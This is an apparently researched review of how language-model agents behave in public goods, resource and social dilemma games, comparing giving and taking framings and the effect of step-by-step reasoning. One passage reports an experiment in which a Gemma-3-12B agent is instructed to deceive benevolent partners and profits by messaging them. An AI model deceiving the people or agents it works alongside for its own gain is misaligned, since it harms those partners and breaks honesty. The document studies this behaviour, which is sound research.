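In plain public goods games, agents commonly begin by giving about half. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three agents decided in each of ten rounds whether to contribute 10 tokens or keep them, knowing how long the game would last. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o. The prompts were in English or Vietnamese, and the multiplier on contributions was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at first, and the share then fell.

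Agents contributed more when the multiplier was higher. At 1.1, a player who contributes loses 6.3 tokens and the group gains 1, while at 2.9 the player loses a third of a token and the group gains 19. Contributions still fell over the rounds, usually sooner and further in Vietnamese than in English, although the rules and payoffs were the same. By the end, the three agents in a group mostly made the same choice, to keep their tokens.

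The starting level of contribution in this experiment depends partly on the personalities, cooperative or selfish, that Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the agents. Agents with selfish personalities contributed at most about 2% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages.

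Bin Tareaf's study suggests that models more generally start by contributing about half their endowment, as people also tend to do. Four copies of a model each received 20 points a round for ten rounds, with a return of 0.4 per point contributed. Of the eleven open-weight models with complete results, eight opened within ten percentage points of half the endowment.

People's contributions typically fall to about 15% by the tenth round, but no model finished close to that level. Seven models finished higher than they started, three didn't change, and one, Qwen3-32B, fell from 15% to zero. Among those that rose, Llama-3.1-8B went from 55% to 97% and Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 99%.

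Declining contributions are therefore not a general feature of language-model groups. One possible reason is that these groups consist of copies, which share the same small biases, whereas a human group usually contains people who lean different ways. If every copy gives slightly less than the previous round's average, contributions fall each round, and if every copy gives slightly more, they rise. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators in the same game, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

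Some models stop cooperating at the end of a game, as a selfish player would. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The cooperation results come largely from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, so they don't measure how much models contribute to a common pool. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through the ninth round, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly all first rounds and still cooperated in 57% of last rounds.

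Affonso also found large shifts between model generations. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Contribution levels measured in early 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how newer models behave.

### Partners who always give

If agents respond to the people or programs around them, a few unconditional contributors might keep a group's contributions from declining. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this with "anchoring agents", simple programs that contribute everything they have in every round. Each group of ten included zero, one or two anchoring agents, and the other members ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

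Players started with 10 tokens and chose what share of their current wealth to contribute each round. The software tripled the pool and divided it equally, and each player's wealth carried over to the next round. Every player would have 590,490 tokens after ten rounds if everyone contributed everything, but still only 10 if nobody contributed. Within a round, however, a contributor got back only 0.3 tokens for each token contributed.

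Without anchors, contributions started at about 55% and fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round. One anchor nearly eliminated the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. Showing agents what each of the others had contributed, instead of only the group's average, helped about as much as one anchor.

The models differed, though. GPT-4.1 contributed the most at the start, and its contributions fell fastest without anchors. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the strongest tendency to increase its contributions as the game went on, and the estimates imply a slight rise even without anchors.

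Hu and colleagues also asked each agent what it expected the others to contribute. With two anchors in the group, agents underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 percentage points more than in groups without anchors, and they gave about 4 points less relative to their own expectations. The researchers interpret this as pessimism combined with strategic free-riding.

Much of that result is arithmetic. In a group without anchors, the members' average contribution equals the average of what their partners give, since everyone is also a partner to the others. When two of the ten members are anchors who always give everything, the other eight must give less on average than their partners do, unless they also give everything. If the eight contribute 60%, each one's nine partners contribute about 69% on average. That 9-point gap is as large as the two effects combined, and it would appear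 even if the anchors hadn't changed anyone's willingness to give.

To see whether the anchors' influence lasted, Hu and colleagues added an eleventh round, in which each agent played once with "9 new strangers" and no anchors. Agents that had spent ten rounds with anchors gave no more than agents that had not, except that GPT-4.1 gave more if it had played with two anchors and could see individual contributions. How much an agent gave depended more on the model than on its earlier rounds. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Flash much more and GPT-4.1 very little.

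This is a demanding test of whether cooperation lasts. The software removed the record of play and kept only a summary of each agent's beliefs, so the anchors could affect the new game only through that summary. The new game also lasted one round, so agents had no selfish reason to encourage future contributions. An agent that had learned to match generous partners would have had no partners' behaviour to match. The result still shows that the anchors' effect depended on their presence.

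### Partners who never give

Backmann and colleagues built MoralSim to test agents in situations where the profitable choice is unethical. In its two-player public goods games, a scripted partner contributes either everything or nothing in every round. One version describes no moral issue. In another, the players are business partners who have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and share them equally, so contributing less means lying about their earnings.

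The table gives the average share that each model contributed in these two versions when it faced no risk of bankruptcy.

| Model | No moral issue, partner gives all | No moral issue, partner gives nothing | Contract, partner gives all | Contract, partner gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 4% | 100% | 82% |
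| Llama-3.3-70B | 45% | 3% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 29% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 2% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

In the version without a moral issue, five models gave a substantial amount to a generous partner and almost nothing to a free-rider. GPT-4o-mini gave only slightly less to the free-rider than to the generous partner. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B gave next to nothing to either.

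The contract changed behaviour greatly. Every model reported practically all of its earnings when its partner did the same, including the three that otherwise gave almost nothing. Six of the nine still reported most or all of their earnings when the partner reported none. Contributions didn't increase the group's total, because the pool isn't multiplied in this version. Each token contributed transfers half a token from the contributor to the partner. The results are therefore better evidence that agents keep agreements than that they are willing to give up earnings for a public good.

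MoralSim's other moral scenarios had less uniform effects. In one, rival companies contribute to a fund for users' privacy; in the other, they help pay for a process that makes a cleaning product safe for the environment. With a generous partner and no risk of bankruptcy, DeepSeek-R1 contributed 88% to the cleaning-product process but 6% to the privacy fund. The risk of bankruptcy often reduced contributions. It cut o3-mini's contributions to the privacy fund from 100% to zero, even with a partner who gave everything.

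A free-rider gains when other agents keep contributing. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four Gemma-3-12B agents choose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning, which keeps the supply from deteriorating but earns nothing for the agent that does it. They instructed three agents to be benevolent and one to deceive the others for its own benefit.

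When the agents could not send messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 a round and the others earned 2.14 each. When they could, it earned 7.13 and the others earned 1.38 each. The group's total rose slightly, and the deceptive agent took all of that increase plus part of what the others had earned before. The experiment used one small model with assigned personalities, but the result is the reverse of Backmann and colleagues' finding that most models withdrew from a partner who gave nothing.

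### Current models and a shared target

The newer models in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game also gave half of their endowment, but largely regardless of whether it would help. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite because firms might run models of this sort in large numbers.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 of their 40 units, an equal share of the group's target of 120, at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Several could correctly identify which of two plans had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, but they contributed about the same amount regardless. The original prompt contains two hints at an equal split and an instruction that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing the normative wording with neutral wording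 made little difference.

Huynh and colleagues then placed single agents with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the agent can't reach the 120-unit target, and everything it gives is wasted. If each partner contributes the maximum of 4 units a round, the group reaches the target in the sixth round without the agent's help. The selfish choice in both cases is to give nothing, but no model did so consistently. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

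This insensitivity to partners contrasts with MoralSim's version without a moral issue, where most models that gave to a generous partner gave far less to a free-rider. The studies differ in both the age of their models and the game they used. A target gives agents a definite amount to aim for, while in a plain public goods game they have only the partner's behaviour and the return on each token to guide them.

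Contributing a steady amount works well in a group of copies that all do the same, but it leaves no margin if another agent contributes less. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in a group, agents that contributed exactly equal shares often missed the target if one other agent stopped contributing in the last round. Groups that had contributed more than their share could still reach it.

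## Which tendencies could hurt in one game and help in the other

In one sentence of their review of earlier work, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that "cognitive tendencies that hinder cooperation in extractive contexts" might help when agents contribute, but they don't name any particular tendency.

Testing this means naming some tendencies and working out how each would affect play in both games. It is easiest to start with a pair of games that differ only in whether players give or take.

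### The same game as giving and as taking

In the public goods game, write t_i for the tokens that player i keeps, so that t_i = e − c_i. The group's total contribution is then N·e − Σt_j, and the player's payoff, (e − c_i) + (α/N)·Σc_j, becomes

π_i = t_i + (α/N)·(N·e − Σt_j).

The new formula describes a taking game. All N·e tokens start in a common pool, and each player may take up to e of them. The experimenters multiply whatever is left by α and divide it equally among the players. Contributing 15 of 20 tokens in the giving game has the same result as taking 5 of a possible 20 in the taking game, so the two are mirror games.

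The incentive to act selfishly is also the same in both games. With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, the pool in the taking game starts at 140. A player who takes one more token gains that token and loses 0.23 from their share of the pool. The net gain is 0.77, the same as a player in the giving game gets by keeping a token.

An agent that responds only to payoffs has no reason to treat mirror games differently, but an agent that responds to anything else might. Suppose all seven agents always pick 15, whether asked how many tokens to give or how many to take. When giving, they keep 5 tokens each and put 105 in the pool, which grows to 168 and returns 24 to each agent, so each ends with 29. When taking, they remove 15 tokens each and leave 35, which grows to 56 and returns 8 to each agent, so each ends with 23.

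Agents that always pick x earn 20 + 0.6x each as givers and 32 − 0.6x as takers. At x = 10, they earn 26 in both games. A higher x raises givers' earnings and lowers takers', and a lower x does the opposite. Agents that open a public goods game near half may therefore just be choosing the middle of the scale, a habit that would make them look equally cooperative in the taking game.

The verb in the question can also matter. An agent that readily does whatever the question mentions will contribute a lot when asked how much to contribute and take a lot when asked how much to take, so this tendency helps cooperation in the first game and hurts it in the second. But an agent that has learned from its training text that contributing is admirable and taking is greedy will contribute a lot and take little, which is cooperative in both games.

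A preference for leaving things as they are would increase cooperation in the extraction game and reduce it in the contribution game, which is the opposite of the conjectured pattern. An agent that does nothing leaves the whole pool intact in the first game but contributes nothing in the second.

Language models sometimes prefer inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 moral scenarios, each in two versions. In one version of a scenario, a friend is waiting for instructions to put down a badly injured deer, and the model decides whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the model decides whether to intervene. Answering "no" both times means choosing inaction even though the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. The models answered this way in 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma-3-12B) of scenarios,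 and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family.

These rates overstate how common the preference is, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% in those scenarios and 17% in a random sample from the full set. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so a model biased towards that word would get the same score. In most of the games here, an agent has to choose a number, and zero is only the closest equivalent to doing nothing. If the software fills in a value beforehand, as in the study by Montero-Porras and colleagues, doing nothing means accepting that value, whether it is generous or greedy.

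Concern for other players' payoffs has the same effect in both mirror games. Suppose an agent values each token another player receives at w times one of its own. When it contributes a token, it loses a net 0.77 tokens and the other six players gain 1.37 in total, so it contributes if w is above about 0.56. Leaving a token in the pool has the same effect on payoffs, so the agent leaves it there under the same condition. A purely selfish agent, with w equal to zero, contributes nothing in one game and takes everything it can in the other.

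Conditional cooperation depends on what an agent expects of the others. If the word "contribute" makes an agent expect generous partners, the agent may cooperate more in the giving game even though its own preferences haven't changed.

### What regrowth and repetition change

The fishery differs from a one-shot public goods game in that agents extract rather than contribute, the stock regrows, and the game repeats. Some tendencies that make no difference in a single round matter a great deal over many rounds.

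A short planning horizon does harm when the reward for cooperating comes later. This is the case in the fishery and in a repeated public goods game with conditional cooperators, but not in a public goods game played only once.

In the repeated public goods game, how far ahead a selfish agent needs to look depends on how its partners respond. Suppose that in the seven-player game, each of the agent's six partners contributes the average of what the other six players gave in the previous round. Contributing one extra token in a single round costs the agent 0.77 tokens. In the next round, each partner gives a sixth of a token more, which adds one token to the pool and returns 0.23 to the agent. The partners then respond to one another's increases, and the extra amount they give shrinks by a sixth each round. The agent has recovered 0.71 tokens after four rounds and 0.82 after five, so it needs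 to look at least five rounds ahead to see a gain from contributing.

If that player calculates exactly and knows that the game lasts 15 rounds, they will contribute all 20 tokens in each of the first ten rounds and nothing in the last five. So a player who calculates their own gain exactly can cooperate for most of a repeated game, though they would contribute nothing in a one-shot game. In the fishery, the same calculation favors restraint only when the player has a long horizon and steady partners.

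Poor calculation fits the conjecture better than a short horizon. An agent that ignores regrowth is likely to overfish. If it also fails to notice that it loses 0.77 on each token it contributes, it may contribute a lot to a one-shot public good. The games' design adds to the contrast. Seven agents that choose at random between 0 and 20 tokens contribute half on average. But if five fishers each choose a whole number of tons at random between 0 and 100, the lake survives the first month less than 1% of the time, because each can choose up to ten times the sustainable catch.

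Conformity preserves whatever level of cooperation a group starts with, and a poor start does far less harm in a public goods game than in the fishery. If everyone copies an opening contribution of 9 tokens instead of 10, each player loses 0.6 tokens a round and nothing worse happens. In the fishery, settling on 11 tons each instead of 10 exhausts the lake in the fourth month. In a one-shot game with simultaneous choices, agents have nothing to copy, although they can still try to match what they expect the others to do.

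Whether following a rule helps depends on the rule. A catch limit protects the fish in a lake if it is set correctly, but a rule of equal division can wipe them out, as it did when GPT-4o-mini agents each took a fifth of the fish. In a threshold public goods game, equal division leads each agent to contribute its share of the target, so the group reaches it. In the linear public goods game, equal division doesn't determine how much each agent should contribute, because the split is equal whether everyone gives zero or everyone gives 20.

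Language models also tend to write agreeably, but the payoffs depend only on the numbers they choose. When agents can't message each other, friendly wording matters only if it changes the writer's own choice. When they can, it can help a group agree on a limit, though that limit may be too high. It can also encourage conditional cooperators to contribute to someone who gives nothing back. Agents that avoid unpleasantness may refuse to exclude a member when the resource can't support everyone, which is one possible explanation for the votes in Rehm's experiment.

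The table sets out what each tendency predicts if everything else about the agent stays the same.

| Tendency | Renewable resource | One-shot public good | Repeated public good with conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring high numbers | Hurts | Helps | Helps |
| Leaving things as they are | Helps | Hurts | Hurts |
| Short planning horizon | Hurts | No effect | Hurts |
| Exact calculation of one's own gain | Helps with a long horizon and steady partners; otherwise hurts | Hurts | Helps with a long horizon, until near the end |
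| Conformity | Helps only if the early catches are sustainable | Depends on what the agent expects of others | Maintains the opening level |
| Rule-following | A correct limit helps; dividing the stock equally hurts | Helps if the rule is to contribute | Helps if the rule is to contribute |
| Agreeable language | Helps if agents agree on a correct limit and keep to it | No effect without messages | Helps if agents keep their promises |
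| Concern for others' payoffs | Helps if the agent accounts for regrowth | Helps | Helps |

Favouring high numbers fits the conjecture most clearly. Poor calculation, the reverse of the fourth row, fits only in some cases, because what an agent does without calculating depends on its other habits. If models overfish mainly because of a short horizon, there is no reason to expect that horizon to make them better contributors.

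### Giving and taking in human experiments

Economists faced a similar puzzle about people long before anyone tested language models. In public goods experiments, people contributed far more than selfish players would, but in common-pool resource experiments, they often extracted at least as much as selfish players would. Andreoni (1994), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, asked whether some of this gap came from describing one choice as helping others and the other as harming them.

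Andreoni had 80 students play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each student divided 60 tokens between a private account, which paid them one cent per token, and a group account, which paid every member half a cent per token. Half of the students read that tokens in the group account benefited the others. The rest read that each token in the private account reduced every other member's earnings by half a cent. To keep the payoffs identical, these students also received 120 cents each round, the amount they would earn from the other four members' tokens if all 240 went into the group account.

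Students who read the positive description put 33.6% of their tokens in the group account, compared with 16.2% for those who read the negative one. They contributed nothing in 34.5% of choices with the positive description and 63.5% with the negative one. By the last round, average contributions were 20.9% and 1.0%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because only one student failed a test of the incentives afterward. Concern for others' payoffs can't explain it alone, since those payoffs were the same under both descriptions. Andreoni concluded that people get more satisfaction from doing good than from not doing harm.

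Andreoni changed only how the effect of the choice was described. Students in both conditions divided tokens between the same two accounts. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, changed the action itself. In their Provision game, four players each have 20 tokens and can contribute to an empty pool. In the Maintenance game, the pool starts with 80 tokens and each player can withdraw up to 20. Each token in the pool at the end is worth 0.4 to every player. If everyone does nothing, each player earns 20 in Provision and 32 in Maintenance, so a preference for the status quo should make people more cooperative in Maintenance.

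They were less cooperative. The table gives the average number of tokens in the pool, out of 80, after everyone had chosen. Each person played only one of the two games.

| Experiment | People | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 288 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| 27 rounds, changing groups | 256 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups | 160 | 16.9 | 10.6 |

When the groups changed, the pool started smaller in Maintenance, but cooperation eventually collapsed in both games. The difference lasted only in fixed groups, where people could hope to influence their partners.

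To find out why, Gächter and colleagues asked each person how much they would contribute or withdraw for every possible average choice by the other three. In Provision, 64% were conditional cooperators and 17% never contributed. In Maintenance, only 42% were conditional cooperators and 28% always withdrew everything. The researchers suggest that people see contributing as kinder than not withdrawing, and so are more willing to reciprocate it. People's conditional cooperation therefore depends on whether others cooperate by contributing or by not withdrawing, as well as on how much they cooperate.

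The option to punish removed the difference. In another experiment, with 172 people in fixed groups, the pool averaged 44.1 tokens in Provision and 43.1 in Maintenance. People in Maintenance punished low cooperators more severely and responded more strongly to punishment. If language models behaved the same way, an experiment with sanctions, such as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues', could hide a difference between giving and taking.

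Gächter and colleagues cite ten earlier studies, of which four found more cooperation in giving games, one found less and five found no significant difference. Chance may explain much of this variation. The researchers simulated 1,000 experiments by drawing random samples of 60 people per game from their own data, and cooperation was lower in Maintenance in 70% of them. With samples of that size, which is typical of the earlier studies, a real difference will often not show up, or will even appear reversed.

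The result also held in a larger and more varied group. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, repeated the one-round comparison online with 704 people in the United States. Cooperation was 52% in Provision and 39% in Maintenance. In a separate experiment, they paid 696 students for correct answers to eight questions about the incentives. Some students misunderstood the incentives in ways that differed between the games, but adjusting for this didn't remove the difference in conditional cooperation.

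### When the taking game is a real resource game

All of these experiments used a linear public good, in which the gain from keeping a token is the same whatever the others do. In resource games, by contrast, harvesting usually becomes more profitable when the others hold back, and whoever harvests the most gains the most from their restraint. *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, 2019) tested whether the game's description still matters under these conditions.

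In one experiment, 312 students in Oslo each played one of three games in groups of four for ten rounds, with either a positive or a negative description. In the resource game, each student split 60 tokens between a safe account, which paid 40 units per token, and a harvesting account, which paid 240 units per token minus the number of tokens the group put into it. Since the group had 240 tokens in total, the harvesting rate equalled the number of tokens the group put in the safe account. The negative description said that harvesting lowered the rate, and the positive one said that restraint raised it.

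Isaksen and colleagues measured cooperation on a scale where 0% is the Nash equilibrium and 100% is the social optimum. In a linear public goods game like Andreoni's, cooperation was 46% with the positive description and 26% with the negative one. In the resource game, it was −3% and −13% respectively, so students harvested slightly more than selfish players would in equilibrium. The difference in the resource game was significant in one statistical test but not in another, and it appeared only after the third round.

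The remaining game was a public goods game with diminishing returns, so contributing paid less when others contributed more, but everyone still shared the benefit equally. Cooperation was 21% with the positive description and 18% with the negative one. Isaksen and colleagues infer that diminishing returns are enough to cancel the effect of the description. This inference is weak because only 12 groups played the game, and a difference as large as the one in the linear game is within the margin of error. The resource game, with 39 groups, is better evidence. Even a large gap between giving and taking in a linear game may therefore be a poor guide to how agents would treat a fishery.

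The direction of the effect also changes between games. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) combined 39 experiments covering 7,262 decisions and found that people are more generous when they choose how much to take from the other person than when they choose how much to give. A dictator doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do and has no generosity to return. Disapproval of taking may therefore be the stronger influence in dictator games, while weaker reciprocity may outweigh it in public goods games. The experiments don't test that explanation directly, but they show that people don't generally prefer to cooperate by giving.

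### Language models and equivalent descriptions

No published experiment seems to have given language models both a public goods game and an exactly equivalent game in which players take from a shared resource. The closest study, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested 82 models on equivalent wordings of a hypothetical group decision. Every living human had to choose between options A and B. Anyone who chose A would survive, while those who chose B would survive only if enough others also chose B.

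When models were told directly that choosing A guaranteed survival, they chose B in 4.3% of replies. When they were told instead that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, and that those who chose B would die if more than half chose A, they chose B in 68.8% of replies. Mistral models went from never choosing B under the first prompt to always choosing it under the second, while DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

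Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative option, but this isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, because everyone would also survive if everyone chose A. Models given the second prompt also have to infer that A is safe, and some may have failed to. The result is strong evidence that models can respond very differently to descriptions with nearly identical consequences. It doesn't show whether they would cooperate more when giving to a shared resource than when taking from one.

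Wording could also affect what agents expect of one another. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, asked GPT-4 to predict how people would behave in dictator games. In one set of games, people either kept all the money or gave it all up, and only the verb differed between games. When the generous option was to "boost" the other person, 5% of people were generous, compared with 29% when the selfish option was to "steal". GPT-4 predicted 37% and 55%, overestimating generosity in both cases but correctly predicting that "steal" would produce the most. A model that predicts wording will influence people may predict the same of its partners in a game, and a conditional cooperator would then adjust its own choice.

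*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) includes two games that are close to a mirror pair, though they weren't designed as one. In the common-pool game, ten agents share 100 tokens and can each take up to 10, and the remaining tokens triple and are divided equally among all ten. This is the taking formula derived above, with N = 10, e = 10 and α = 3. In the public goods game, however, agents divide their tokens among three accounts with different returns, so it doesn't mirror the common-pool game. A true mirror would give each agent 10 tokens to keep or contribute, triple the contributions and divide them equally among all ten.

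## What step-by-step reasoning does in each kind of game

Researchers can test the effect of exact calculation fairly directly by having a model reason step by step before it answers. If reasoning makes an agent better at calculating its own gain, the agent should contribute less to a one-shot public good and show more restraint when it harvests a resource that regrows. The evidence that reasoning lowers contributions is strong for several models from 2024 and early 2025. The evidence that it increases restraint is weaker, and some recent models refuse to contribute whether or not they reason.

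### What a selfish player should calculate

A one-shot public goods game and a fishery differ in length as well as in whether players give or take. The table shows these two differences separately for a selfish player who calculates correctly.

| | One round | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | Contribute nothing | Contribute, if partners respond and the end is far enough off |
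| Taking from a shared resource | Take more than is best for the group | Hold back, if partners are steady and the end is far enough off |

In both kinds of game, an agent that correctly calculates its payoffs will act selfishly unless it has future gains to protect, which can make cooperation the better choice. Reasoning may seem to increase cooperation in extraction games and reduce it in contribution games only because researchers usually compare a repeated resource game with a one-shot public goods game. If so, reasoning should also raise contributions in a repeated public goods game where partners respond to each other's choices.

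### Reasoning before a one-shot contribution

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game in a group of four. Each player has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. Contributions double and are split equally among the four players. Contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off than keeping, whatever the others do, but if everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. Li and Shirado gave the model no goal and told it that everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, was uncertain.

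GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. The researchers then used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its conclusion. With five or six steps, the contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o to answer, reflect on the outcomes, and answer again, which cut contributions by 57.7%.

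Step-by-step reasoning and reflection both change more than the quality of the calculation. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, examined the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, and compared the outcomes. Its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt had never asked for self-interest, so the reasoning added a goal. Asking a model to reflect may suggest that its first answer was wrong, and a model that has just chosen to contribute can change its answer only by keeping the points.

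Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning, using 100 trials per game. Each cell in the table lists the result without reasoning first, then the result with it. The dictator column shows the average share of 100 points that a model gave to a partner who had none.

| Models compared | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% | 50%, 42% |
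| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% | 41%, 32% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. The researchers switched reasoning on and off within one model only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its contributions changed least. The other comparisons each use two models, which may differ in training as well as in how long they reason. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in fewer than a quarter of trials even without reasoning.

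In the dictator game, the reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42%, so they weren't simply maximising their own points. A selfish dictator would give nothing, since the partner can't respond.

Three further games tested whether a model would pay to punish another player. When one player had taken points from another, for example, GPT-4o paid to penalise the taker in 98% of trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59%. Gemini's reasoning version also punished less than its non-reasoning version in all three games. With DeepSeek and Claude, reasoning reduced punishment in one game and increased it in the other two.

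Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback favours cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques carry over a zero-sum approach from earlier work on programs that beat people at poker. That history isn't needed to explain free-riding in the public goods game, because contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off in any case. The poker explanation would be more useful if reasoning also made models defect when cooperation was in their own interest.

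### Mixed groups over ten rounds

The researchers next tested every four-player combination of GPT-4o and o1 in the public goods game. Each combination played a ten-round game 100 times. The researchers didn't tell the agents in advance that the game would repeat. After each round, the agents learned the others' choices and received another 100 points to play with the same group.

All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to count only the group's gain beyond the points its members were given. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four players can gain at most 4,000 over ten rounds. If so, the GPT-4o groups made 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 19%, which is consistent with o1's contribution rate of about 20%.

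In groups with two agents of each model, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o contributed 95% of the time in the first round and o1 20%, which gives an expected 195 points for each o1 agent and 120 for each GPT-4o agent. Over the following rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 more, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50%.

The rise in o1's contributions shows that reasoning doesn't make a model always play as if the game had only one round. A selfish player might contribute more after noticing that its partners respond to its choices, but o1 could also have been copying its partners. Groups of o1 agents had the same opportunity to build cooperation and still contributed only about a fifth of the time.

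### Recent models defect with or without reasoning

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four social dilemmas. One is a three-player public goods game in which a contributor gets back half of each point contributed, as in Li and Shirado's game. The others are the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each do best by slightly undercutting the other.

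In the one-shot versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash almost always made the selfish choice. Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, cooperated about half the time in three games but kept its points about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

If models now free-ride without reasoning, reasoning can't be the cause. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. Such a model might have learned the conclusion of the calculation without having to do it.

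The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because the researchers told every model to maximise its own total points and asked all of them except Gemini with its reasoning off to think step by step. So Qwen3-30B, which counts as a non-reasoning model here, still wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that the prompt matters a great deal. It contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's trials when it answered immediately with no stated goal, but in only about 20% here.

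That leaves Gemini 3 Flash as the only model that defected without writing any reasoning, and its prompt had told it to pursue its own points. This is good evidence that a recent model can find the selfish answer quickly when asked, but it doesn't show what the model would do without that instruction.

### When contributing is in an agent's interest

The main purpose of *CoopEval* was to change the games so that selfish players have reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tried four kinds of change, one of them in two versions:

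- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player can see a partner's past choices. In a fuller version, players also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance, and it can depend on how many others have also delegated.
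- **Contracts.** Players can agree to pay one another depending on what each does.

The agents themselves propose the mediators and contracts, then vote on them.

In the public goods game, repetition is enough to make contributing the better choice for a selfish player. If all three players contribute their one point, each gets 1.5. A player who keeps the point while the others contribute gets 2, a gain of 0.5. If the others then never contribute again, that player gets 1 point instead of 1.5 in every later round. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts four more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 2 points, four times the gain.

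The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The public goods figures are rescaled from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Change to the game | All four games | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 32% | 17% |
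| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | 10% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% |

In the public goods game, about 90% of the agents' explanations appealed to their own payoff. Agents with that aim free-ride in the one-shot game and can contribute when doing so raises their payoff, but these agents didn't follow that reasoning reliably. In the repeated game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often kept their points in the first round, so groups containing several models realised only a third of the possible gain.

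The researchers also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned the most. In the unchanged games, this switching removed nearly all of the remaining cooperation. In games with repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised cooperation to at least 99% of the possible gain. The models that earn the most can therefore also be the most cooperative, if the rules reward cooperation.

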